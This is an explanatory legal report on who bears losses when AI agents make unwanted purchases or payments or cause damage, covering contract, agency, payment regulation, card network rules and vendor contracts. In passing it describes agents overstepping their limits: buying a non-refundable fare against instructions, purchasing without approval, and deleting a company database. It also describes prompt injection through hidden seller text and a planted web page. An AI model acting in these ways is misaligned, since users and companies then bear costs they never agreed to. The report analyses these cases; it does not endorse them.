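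The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented a valid access token, which the user may have approved weeks earlier for other purchases. Luitel wants the provider to sign a record that links the user's account, the agent and the task, and includes limits that every company checks before it acts. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. But Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the companies' systems.

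AP2's mandates supply part of that link when everyone uses them. Even with a complete record, the parties still have to settle the shirt's return and who pays for it. The specification does not cover how to resolve disputes, how long companies must keep mandates or how others can retrieve them.

The designers reply that AP2 is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use to establish their own liability rules. In a dispute, a card network could compare the signed Checkout Mandate with the user's complaint. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, made a similar case for Verifiable Intent, saying that "everyone needs facts, not guesswork" if something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

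This is a reasonable answer for a technical standard, but it is also an admission that the critics' main point is correct. In the flight case, a network that compared the mandate with the charge would find that they matched exactly, and might well reject the complaint. Who bears the loss then depends on the payment rules and contracts.

Visa seems to expect disputes in which neither the user nor the merchant did anything wrong. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, described a case in which the user's intent and the merchant's processing were both fine but "something happened in the middle", according to Fortune (2026). He said Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent this.

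### The privacy cost

Better evidence requires companies to record more about what people want. An open mandate may list products the user considered but never bought, or shops they were willing to use. A merchant that learned the user would pay up to $400 would have less reason to offer a ticket at $380.

AP2 reduces this exposure in two ways. It sends the basket to the merchant and the payment limits to the payment companies, with a shared hash that lets both sides match the two in a dispute. It also lets the agent hide individual details behind hashes and reveal only those a company needs for its check. If a mandate permits five shops, the one that makes the sale doesn't have to learn about the other four. Companies can still share the mandates under separate agreements, which AP2 does not govern.

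Hiding details works less well once a dispute begins, because no one can prove what the full mandate contained unless someone kept it. The original conversation, which Luitel proposes that the provider preserve, is the hardest record to trim. For example, if a user asked for a refundable ticket because their father was in hospital, the message proving that the ticket had to be refundable would also reveal his illness.

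## Is a user bound by what the agent agrees to?

The user in the flight case may want to argue that they have no contract with the airline because they asked the agent for a refundable ticket. This argument will probably fail in most places. Courts can hold the user to the purchase by treating the agent as a tool, so that its order is the user's own act, or by treating it like a human representative with limited authority. The second view gives the user more room to object, because they can argue that the agent exceeded its authority.

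### Tool or representative

Courts have long treated computers as tools. In 1972 a US federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued by mistake. The court reasoned that a computer follows the directions of the people who program it, so those people are responsible for its errors.

The second view draws on agency law, the rules for representatives who make contracts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A representative has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever that reasonably implies. Apparent authority exists when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative may act. Suppose a shop owner privately forbids the manager to order more than $5,000 of stock, and the manager orders $8,000 from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. The manager had no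 actual authority for that order, but the owner is probably still bound, because the owner appointed the manager and managers normally order stock.

If the representative had neither kind of authority, the principal can reject the contract or ratify it, which means accepting it afterwards. If the principal rejects it, the outsider can usually claim compensation from the representative.

Software cannot be an agent in this strict sense, because agency is a relationship between legal persons. Representatives agree to act, owe the principal loyalty and can be sued for exceeding their authority. None of this applies to a program, which also has no money to pay compensation. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, therefore classed computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A judge could still apply the idea of limited authority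 to software by analogy.

The agent provider, however, is a legal person and could be the user's representative, like a human travel agency. Providers have reason to resist this role. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* advises them to consider contract terms that disclaim responsibility for purchases, but notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all responsibility on the user.

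### The American statutes

American legislation takes the tool view. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model that states can adopt as their own law. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". Section 14 has three rules:

- Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms.
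- An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that this will complete the sale.
- Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

Under Section 14, a contract can be formed even if no human intended the particular purchase. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under Section 9, an order is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment extends this to orders sent by the person's electronic agent. One of its examples is a computer programmed to reorder goods when stock runs low.

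The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they also foresaw programs that might learn and act autonomously. They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition "accordingly, in order to recognize such new capabilities". A user could cite this comment to argue that a language model is no longer a mere tool, while a merchant could cite it to argue that the Act covers language models too.

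UETA is law in the District of Columbia and every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. Section 14 in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* closely follows the model Act's wording. Other states have changed parts of the Act, and DLA Piper (2021) singled out California for its much longer list of exempt transactions.

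Congress passed a matching federal law, E-SIGN, in 2000. The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law must determine whether that condition is met, which is the hardest part of the flight dispute because the user is arguing that the purchase should not count as theirs.

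### The UN model law and unexpected actions

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", which includes language models, since they can produce different outputs from the same input.

Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. An unexpected result does not by itself change this. In the official guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the action should be attributed to whoever has the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. For a consumer's shopping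 agent, these factors conflict somewhat, because the provider controls most of the settings but the user gets the goods. The action still seems more likely to be attributed to the user, because the order is in their name and for their benefit.

Article 8 then offers a limited way out. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
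2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 would help the user in the kettle purchase, where a seller's hidden text steered the agent to that seller's product. The guide applies the article to interference by third parties as well as to programming errors. A seller that plants the text itself has an even weaker claim to rely on the result, because it could hardly deny knowing that the user didn't expect it. An honest seller would keep the sale even if the agent picked its kettle for a bad reason.

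Article 8 has two large gaps, however. Countries that adopt the model law may leave the article out, because some delegates thought existing contract law was sufficient. The parties to a contract can also agree to exclude it, so a merchant could try to do so in its standard terms, subject to consumer protection law.

No country appears to have enacted the 2024 law yet. UNCITRAL's official status table of 1 September 2026 has no column for it, and its list of model laws ends with a 2022 text (UNCITRAL, 2026). Adoption may come indirectly. The Cambridge International Law Journal describes how the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade includes automated contracting, though member countries are free to ignore that model law too. For now, Article 8 is mainly a guide to how a legislature or court might reason.

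### Whose knowledge counts?

Article 8 depends on what the other party knew, which is hard to establish when that party also uses a program. The leading case is Quoine v B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut its system off from outside market prices, and most orders for the cryptocurrency ether disappeared. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers had too little security for their loans, and automatically bought ether to close their positions. B2C2's program was still selling. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the market had too few orders, so the purchases went through at about 250 times the normal price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

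Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would knowingly pay such a price. Four of the five judges disagreed. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always did exactly what their code required, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2 in unusual markets and did not know that it would profit from other people's mistakes. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

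The majority's test works poorly for an AI agent. The user may have typed a single sentence, and the people who trained the model know nothing about the sale. Suppose an airline accidentally lists a $3,800 seat at $38 and an agent buys it while its user is asleep. Neither the user nor any programmer knew of the error. But the agent's log may contain the words "this looks like a pricing mistake", and the airline would surely argue that the user should be treated as having known. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule on state of mind, but the Commission omitted it and left the matter to judges. Lord Mance's approach is probably easier to apply, because it does not require a court to attribute a state of mind to the program or to anyone behind it.

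### When the company's own chatbot is wrong

Moffatt v Air Canada, decided in February 2024, involved a human customer and an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But a page it linked to stated that the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

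Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

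The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the contract, though commentators often describe the case as a company being bound by its chatbot's promise. A small-claims tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts. The case is still good evidence that judges will have little patience with a business that blames its software. It is weaker support for holding consumers to their agents' mistakes, because a ChatGPT subscriber has less say in choosing and controlling the agent than Air Canada had with its chatbot.

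No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether a consumer must honour a purchase that an AI agent made against instructions. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, probably the best-known dispute over a shopping agent, is about access to a website, not whether a purchase is valid. Most of these purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit, and a refund or chargeback may resolve a dispute before it reaches court.

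### The non-refundable ticket

Under the tool view, the user is bound by the ticket purchase. The airline's website and the user's agent are both electronic agents, their interaction formed a contract under section 14, and the order is the user's act. The case for binding the user is even stronger if the user approved the ticket on a review screen, because a person then agreed to this specific purchase.

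Under the agency view, the agent lacked actual authority because the user had allowed only a refundable ticket. The airline would argue that the agent had apparent authority, since the user had given it a working card and their personal details, and a $380 ticket is an ordinary thing to buy with them. If that argument succeeded, the user's private instruction would make no more difference than the shop owner's $5,000 limit did.

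This argument assumes that the airline knew it was dealing with a representative. But most agent orders go through stores' ordinary pages, where a merchant may mistake the agent for the customer. An airline that made this mistake would have formed no belief about anyone's authority to act for the customer. A court would probably still hold the user responsible for letting a program order in their name, but that reasoning would be close to the view that the agent is a tool.

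A signed mandate could change the result. If the mandate the airline received stated "refundable fares only", the airline could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to buy this ticket. A mandate that stated only the $400 limit would strengthen the airline's case.

### Mistake

The user could accept that there was a contract but ask to cancel it for mistake. In most of the United States, one side's mistake about a basic assumption can be enough if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. English law is narrower and generally requires that the mistake was about the terms and that the other side knew of it. In a 1939 case, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound that he meant per piece. There was no binding contract because the buyer must have realised the mistake.

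Neither rule is likely to help with the flight. Many travellers choose non-refundable tickets to save money, so nothing about the order would have alerted the airline. An order for 40 seats in one passenger's name would have alerted it.

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error they made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly after learning of it and return what they received, without having benefited from it. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page could use this rule.

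The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 as letting users avoid purchases made by their own agents if they had no opportunity to correct an error. The text and official comment do not seem to support this. The rule covers errors a human makes in dealing with the other side's machine, and the comment leaves errors made by an electronic agent to the general law of mistake. The user could argue that the shopping agent is "another person's" because it belongs to its provider. But the rule requires the user to notify that other person and return the purchase to them, which makes sense only if they are the seller. The rule also does not apply if there is a confirmation screen, according to the comment, and most airline websites have one.

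### Withdrawal rights

EU and UK law let consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they often do not need to prove a mistake. For goods, the period starts on delivery. A user who received the wrong kettle could send it back, though they might have to pay the return postage. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites.

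These rights do not cover the flight, because the EU and the UK exclude passenger transport. Hotel rooms, car hire and event tickets for specific dates are also exempt, since a seller may be unable to resell them after a late cancellation. Fresh food is exempt too, so the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought without approval would have been hard to return. Many purchases that people hope to delegate, such as travel and groceries, therefore have the least protection.

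American law has no general right of this kind for online purchases, but a long-standing Department of Transportation rule requires airlines to let customers hold a fare or cancel free of charge for 24 hours if they book at least a week before departure. The user in the flight case noticed the problem a week later, when their plans changed. If they had checked the fare conditions on the day of purchase, they might have got a full refund.

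The law firm Linklaters lists how cooling-off periods apply to purchases by agents as an open legal issue. The right to withdraw should survive, since the buyer is still a consumer. In the EU and the UK, the cooling-off period can run for up to a year longer if the seller fails to inform the consumer of this right. It is less clear whether the seller has informed the consumer when an agent reads the notice but doesn't pass it on. Treating the agent as the user's tool suggests that notifying the agent is enough, but a court could decide otherwise if it focuses on what the consumer actually learned.

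### Should the user be bound?

The best argument for binding the user is that the seller cannot see the instructions the user gave the agent. The airline offered a fare on published terms, received an order that matched them and held a seat. The user chose to delegate, chose which agent to use and would have kept the savings if it had found a bargain. If a private instruction could cancel a sale, users could keep any purchase an agent made if their plans held and disown it if their plans changed. The user in the flight case is honest, but complained only after their plans changed, as a dishonest user would have done.

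The user can argue for release from the contract on the ground that they were not careless. They gave a clear instruction, could not foresee that the agent would ignore half of it and had no means of testing the software. The provider could have checked the fare's conditions against the request before payment. The law that treats software as its user's tool developed for machines that did what their owners set them to do, and it seems harsh to apply it when an agent fails to follow instructions.

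These are good reasons for someone other than the user to bear the loss, but they are mostly reasons for the provider to bear it, not the airline. Even if the user is bound by the sale, [the provider may still have to compensate them](#), and UNCITRAL's guide expressly preserves such claims.

It makes most sense to release the user from the sale itself when the seller knew of the error or could easily have found out, as Article 8 provides. A seller that hides instructions for agents in its listing should lose the sale, and so should one that receives a signed condition and ignores it. This rule would also give sellers a reason to check mandates, and users a reason to put their conditions where the seller can read them.

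## Who bears the loss when an agent makes the wrong payment?

Even if the airline can hold the user to the $380 ticket, the user may be able to recover the money through their bank or card network. That depends largely on whether payment law treats the charge as authorised. There are three main cases: a thief used stolen credentials, the agent exceeded its instructions, or the agent followed them and still bought badly. American law protects users well in the first case, but gives them little protection in the other two, where they chose the agent themselves.

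### Stolen credentials

Suppose a thief finds a user's debit card details in a coding agent's logs and spends $380. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts "without actual authority" and from which the consumer "receives no benefit". If the bank refuses a refund, it has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

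The user's share of the loss depends on how soon they report it:

- They lose up to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning about it.
- They lose up to $500 if they take longer.
- They can lose everything the thief takes more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, if an earlier report would have prevented it.

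A consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The official commentary on the regulation gives the example of a consumer who writes a PIN on the card. The same limits should therefore protect a user whose agent copied a password into a log.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, defines unauthorised use as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The cardholder owes at most $50 for such use, and nothing for charges made after they notify the bank that issued the card. Card networks promise "zero liability", subject to some conditions.

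When a thief makes a purchase on someone else's card, the merchant often bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the issuer first reimburses the cardholder and can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and so to the merchant, unless the merchant has good evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

Wire transfers are riskier for the customer. Every state has adopted Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most wires and also covers commercial payment orders. A wire binds a customer who authorised it or is "otherwise bound by it under the law of agency". It also counts as the customer's order, "whether or not authorized", if the bank and customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving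 that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff or systems. That would be hard to prove if the password came from the logs of the customer's AI agent.

Consumers may have somewhat more protection than this. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that the statute behind Regulation E can cover part of a wire that a consumer orders online. Citibank, the defendant, appealed.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

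The user in the flight case is in a much weaker position because they gave the agent access to the card. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by a person whom the consumer "furnished" with the card or password, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, "exceeds the authority given". A parent who lends a teenager a debit card for $40 of groceries therefore has no claim against the bank if the teenager spends $300 on games.

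Arguing that software is not a person, and that the exclusion therefore does not apply, is unlikely to help the user. If the agent is just a tool, the user started the transfer, and a transfer is unauthorised only if someone else started it. If the agent provider started it, the user gave access to a company, which the regulation counts as a person. The user also received a ticket, which the bank could call a benefit.

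*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin, calls this question "largely settled" between users and their banks. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software to merchants, is more cautious because regulators have not yet applied these definitions to AI agents. Goodwin is probably right about debit cards, since the commentary's example is so similar.

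Paying by credit card does not change much. The commentary on Regulation Z gives nearly the same example of a family member or co-worker, and apparent authority is a broad standard. But state law determines whether that authority exists, so the user has slightly more room to argue, especially if the airline received a mandate limited to refundable fares.

Under both regulations, the user can limit future losses by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Disconnecting the agent in its own settings may not be enough if it still has a working card number.

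A company whose agent wires too much money will usually bear the loss, because the agent used the company's login and passed the agreed security check. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the wire, the company generally cannot cancel it without that bank's agreement and may have to pursue the recipient for the excess.

### An agent that an outsider manipulates

Prompt injection falls somewhere between theft and an agent exceeding its instructions. Suppose hidden text on a web page leads an agent to pay a criminal $380. The bank can argue that the user gave the agent access and must bear the loss. The user can reply that the criminal started the payment, using the agent as a tool.

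The commentaries on both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or password from the consumer through fraud. The credit card commentary also includes transactions that someone "otherwise initiated" through fraud, which fits a manipulated agent better, so a credit card user seems to have the stronger argument. But when a scammer persuades a consumer to send the money themselves, American banks generally treat the payment as authorised, and they could treat a payment by the consumer's agent the same way.

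No reported decision appears to settle who bears the loss when an agent makes the wrong payment. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents' transactions to lead to litigation.

### An agent that follows its instructions and buys badly

Goodwin's alert gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every condition the user set, but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition, but an issuer would probably treat the payment as authorised.

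Credit card users can instead claim a billing error. Regulation Z lets them dispute a charge for goods or services "not accepted by the consumer or the consumer's designee", or not delivered as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and they can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days.

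This works if a shop sends a different kettle from the one the agent ordered, but it does not work well if the shop sends the right kettle and the user dislikes it. A merchant could also argue that the agent was the user's "designee" and accepted the purchase for them. No one seems to have tested whether software can be a designee.

Regulation E has no equivalent protection for unsatisfactory debit card purchases, so the user has to rely on the network's chargeback rules, the merchant's refund policy or the bank's goodwill.

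### What banks' terms add

CBS News reported in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that large American banks found personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts in October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risks.

Wells Fargo then changed its terms, effective 24 November. In its summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank warns that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stronger wording from the new section itself, under which an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not screen agents' activities, even when someone has manipulated the agent's inputs. Customers must revoke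 an agent's access themselves, notify the bank and keep proof.

Citi has added a similar section, and Bank of America and JPMorgan have told customers they are responsible for what agents do with their logins, according to Faisal. Colliander (2026) writes in *Bankerna* that large banks are tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants.

For consumers, these terms probably change less than the wording suggests. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated all transactions by human representatives as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". The statute behind Regulation E also prohibits agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, and the new section applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation". If a court decided that a payment caused by prompt injection was unauthorised, the bank could not use its terms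 to avoid a refund.

Bank terms that put agent losses on customers matter more for businesses, because Regulation E does not protect business accounts. The terms could also discourage consumers from making claims they would win. By early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

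### Europe and Britain

EU law gives the user in the flight case a better argument, though it is still untested. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank's record that someone used the card correctly does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer can lose up to €50 if a thief used a lost or stolen card, or the full amount if the payer was grossly negligent.

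The user could argue that they consented only to a refundable ticket. The directive has no express rule like the American one on relatives and co-workers who exceed their authority. But if the user approved the $380 charge with a fingerprint, they could hardly deny consenting to it. And if they gave the agent their banking password, the bank might call that gross negligence.

The directive also covers companies licensed to start payments from a customer's bank account. If such a company starts an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first, and the company must then compensate the bank if it was responsible. This rule would also apply to an agent provider with this licence, but it does not cover ordinary card purchases.

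The UK has kept much the same system, with a £35 limit instead of €50. For items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, British credit card users can also claim against the card issuer if the seller misdescribes the purchase or breaks the contract. This would not help with the flight, because the airline sold the fare as advertised.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most consumers who fall for bank transfer scams, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Someone who pays a fake shop by bank transfer would usually qualify. It is less clear whether they would qualify if the shop deceived only their agent.

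The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is unlikely to settle these questions. Negotiators reached a political agreement on it in November 2025, but it still did not apply a year later. Chargeflow notes that legal summaries of the agreed text focus on bank transfer scams and outsourcing.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, deals with agents more directly. When consumers first use an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet conditions such as a maximum price, or none. The proposal contains no rule on who bears a payment loss, but a record of the consumer's choice would be useful evidence in a dispute.

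### Visa and Mastercard

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow's description of the version in section 4.1.23 of Visa's rulebook of 24 October, a registered agent provider must check the cardholder's identity and get their consent before it stores a card or acts on instructions. It may buy only within the criteria the cardholder set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

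Rule 4.1.23.10 then makes the cardholder responsible for the provider's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's company newsletter *when the first agent purchase gets disputed*. The newsletter notes a tension between this rule and the duties Visa places on providers. In the flight case, the provider would have broken its duty to stay within the user's criteria, but the user would be responsible for the result.

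The rule is probably less powerful than it sounds. Visa says its rulebook governs the banks and other financial institutions in its system, and it refers cardholders with questions about a charge to their card issuer. The cardholder is not a party to these rules, so an issuer would need support in its own card agreement to enforce this one against a cardholder. Even then, the issuer could not take away the cardholder's rights under Regulation E or Regulation Z.

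Visa has also not created a separate dispute procedure for agents or told issuers how much weight to give the rule. The rule may mainly help merchants, who could respond to an "I did not authorise this" claim by showing that the order came from a registered provider. Visa can remove a provider from the programme, but that does not get the user's money back.

Mastercard has said less. Its public transaction rules did not mention agents as of May 2026, according to a legal analysis that Chargeflow cites. Mastercard's pages on Agent Pay do not explain how it will handle disputes.

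For now, both networks handle agent purchases through their ordinary dispute categories. Who loses often depends on how the cardholder describes the problem:

- **The cardholder says they did not authorise the payment.** The issuer usually bears the loss if a verified agent paid with a token through a network's agent programme. The merchant usually bears it if the agent typed card details into an ordinary checkout.
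- **The cardholder accepts that the agent acted for them but objects to what it bought.** The merchant bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched its listing and the user's recorded instructions.

This gives users a reason to describe a disappointing purchase as fraud, although that claim would be false if they knew the agent had made the purchase. The agent provider does not pay in any of these cases, because network rules have no procedure for charging it.

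### American Express and ChatGPT Wallet

American Express has taken the opposite approach to Visa. On 14 April 2026 it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which covers eligible cardholders for charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. The cardholder must have approved the agent, and the agent must have sent a signed record of what the cardholder wanted to buy.

The announcement does not say whether American Express or the merchant absorbs the cost. Chargeflow suggests that American Express can make this promise more easily because it runs a closed network. Visa and Mastercard would have to get thousands of banks to agree.

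According to Chargeflow's summary of the ChatGPT Wallet terms, OpenAI is not the merchant and does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. It may share its records of the purchase.

Under the same terms, the user approves a particular seller, the goods, the price and the delivery arrangements, as they appear on the screen before payment. The user has to approve again if anything important on that screen changes. Refund conditions are not on this list, so the user in the flight case could argue that they never approved a non-refundable fare. The airline could reply that everything the user did approve was correct.

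### Tracing the $380

The table covers payments on American cards where the user told the agent to buy a refundable ticket and did not see the fare before the agent paid.

| Card | The user's best argument | Likely result | How certain is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | The agent had no authority to buy this fare | The user loses $380 unless the airline or bank agrees to a refund | Fairly clear from the commentary on Regulation E, but untested for AI agents |
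| Visa or Mastercard credit card | The agent had no authority, or the airline did not deliver the ticket "as agreed" | The user probably loses $380, because the airline supplied the fare it advertised | Untested |
| American Express card with a registered agent | The agent made a mistake that the protection covers | The user may get $380 back if the signed record included "refundable" | Untested |

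If the user had approved the fare on a review screen, all three arguments would be weaker, even with American Express, because the user would seem to have made the same mistake as the agent. If a thief had bought the ticket instead, a user who reported it promptly would lose at most $50 with any of these cards, and usually nothing.

The airline could also lose the $380 despite having done nothing wrong, for example if it missed the deadline to answer a chargeback.

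### Who should pay?

Banks argue that they cannot see what a customer told an agent, and that the customer chose the agent. This argument is good in the flight case but weaker when a bank has joined an agent programme and issued a token specifically for an agent, because the bank then knows that software is spending the money and can help design the limits.

Merchants can argue that they filled a valid order on published terms. Goodwin notes that large merchants can use contracts to make the agent provider bear the risk of disputes over an agent's authority, but smaller merchants are less likely to have the bargaining power to do this. Goodwin also expects some customers who simply regret a purchase to claim it was a billing error.

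Merchants also worry about their overall dispute rate, because card networks monitor merchants whose rate is too high. Chargeflow describes a hypothetical merchant whose customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders. If agents placed 20% of its orders and customers disputed 6% of those, its overall rate would rise to 1.68%. Visa's usual threshold is 1.5% for merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agent orders, so it is too early to say how serious this problem is.

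Card networks need users to trust agents and merchants to accept them. Visa's rule reassures merchants that a cardholder cannot easily disown an agent's purchase. American Express's protection reassures cardholders instead. Visa's approach gives providers less reason to prevent mistakes, because someone else pays for them.

Consumer advocates usually want losses to fall on companies that can prevent them or spread the cost. The National Consumer Law Center supported a 2024 bill that would have extended federal protection to payments that scammers trick consumers into making. The same reasoning would protect a user whose agent fell for a scam. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* argues that regulators should act now on shopping agents.

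A New York enforcement attorney proposed at a banking industry conference in November that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). This seems the fairest rule for the flight case, because the provider, unlike the airline and the bank, had the user's instruction.

Providers could fairly object that users sometimes give vague instructions or change their minds later. The rule would therefore work best for conditions that the user clearly stated and the provider recorded. It would not settle the case of the connecting flight, in which the user never mentioned customs.

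New York's financial regulator may hold banks responsible first, because it supervises banks but not merchants. In June 2026 its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said that agent purchases create unresolved liability problems. Ashurst Perkins Coie predicts in *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* that the regulator will hold the licensed company behind a financial product responsible, even when an agent chose the product. The regulator has not proposed such a rule.

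Holding banks responsible could be combined with making AI providers pay. As in the EU rule for companies that start payments, the bank could refund the user promptly and then recover the money from the provider if the agent had ignored a recorded instruction. The user would not have to sue a technology company over $380, and the provider would have a financial reason to check the fare conditions. Banks would probably resist paying first, especially when the provider is a small start-up that might be unable to repay them.

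## When must the company behind the agent pay for damage?

If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the company cannot ask a bank for a refund, so it has to bear the loss, claim on its insurance or recover the money from a supplier, such as the agent provider, the model developer or the cloud host. The company usually has a contract with at least one of these suppliers, and in most business disputes that contract matters more than whether anyone was careless.

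### What the vendors' contracts promise

Cursor, whose agent deleted the PocketOS database, has a *Master Services Agreement* for business customers and *Terms of Service* for people whose employer has no such agreement. Anthropic, the model developer, has *Commercial Terms of Service* for businesses that buy from it directly. Railway, the cloud host, has an *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) for enterprise customers.

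| | Cursor, business | Cursor, other users | Anthropic, business | Railway, enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Works substantially as its documentation describes | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | Reasonable efforts to reach 99.5% availability, otherwise "as is" |
| Most the vendor will pay | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
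| Exceptions to that cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct | None for misconduct | None for misconduct | Fraud, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Lost data | No compensation | No compensation for indirect or intangible losses | No compensation | No compensation, with the same exceptions as the cap |
| What the customer must do | Assess the agent's output, keep backups | Assess the agent's output | Decide where a person should review output | Keep backups outside Railway |
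| Outsiders' claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property | American intellectual property |

If a contract caps damages at 12 months of fees, a business that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, even if it lost $200,000. If the provider in the flight case used terms like Cursor's, a user who paid $20 a month could recover at most $120 of the $380.

When an agent deletes a database, the contract's exclusion of liability for lost data matters more than its cap on damages, because the exclusion can reduce the payment to zero. Railway's terms remove both limits if Railway was grossly negligent. Cursor's business agreement removes only the cap, so on a literal reading the customer still gets nothing for lost data, however careless Cursor was.

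Both sets of Cursor terms also put "all risks" of automatic code execution on customers who turn it on. Schneider's *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (2025) records that in June 2025, ten months before the PocketOS deletion, Cursor made users responsible for the risks of its agent's suggestions.

The terms in the last row of the table leave deployers exposed to claims from their own customers. If a car rental firm sued PocketOS over lost bookings, none of these contracts would require a vendor to cover the claim, because their indemnities (promises to pay for outsiders' claims) cover only intellectual property claims.

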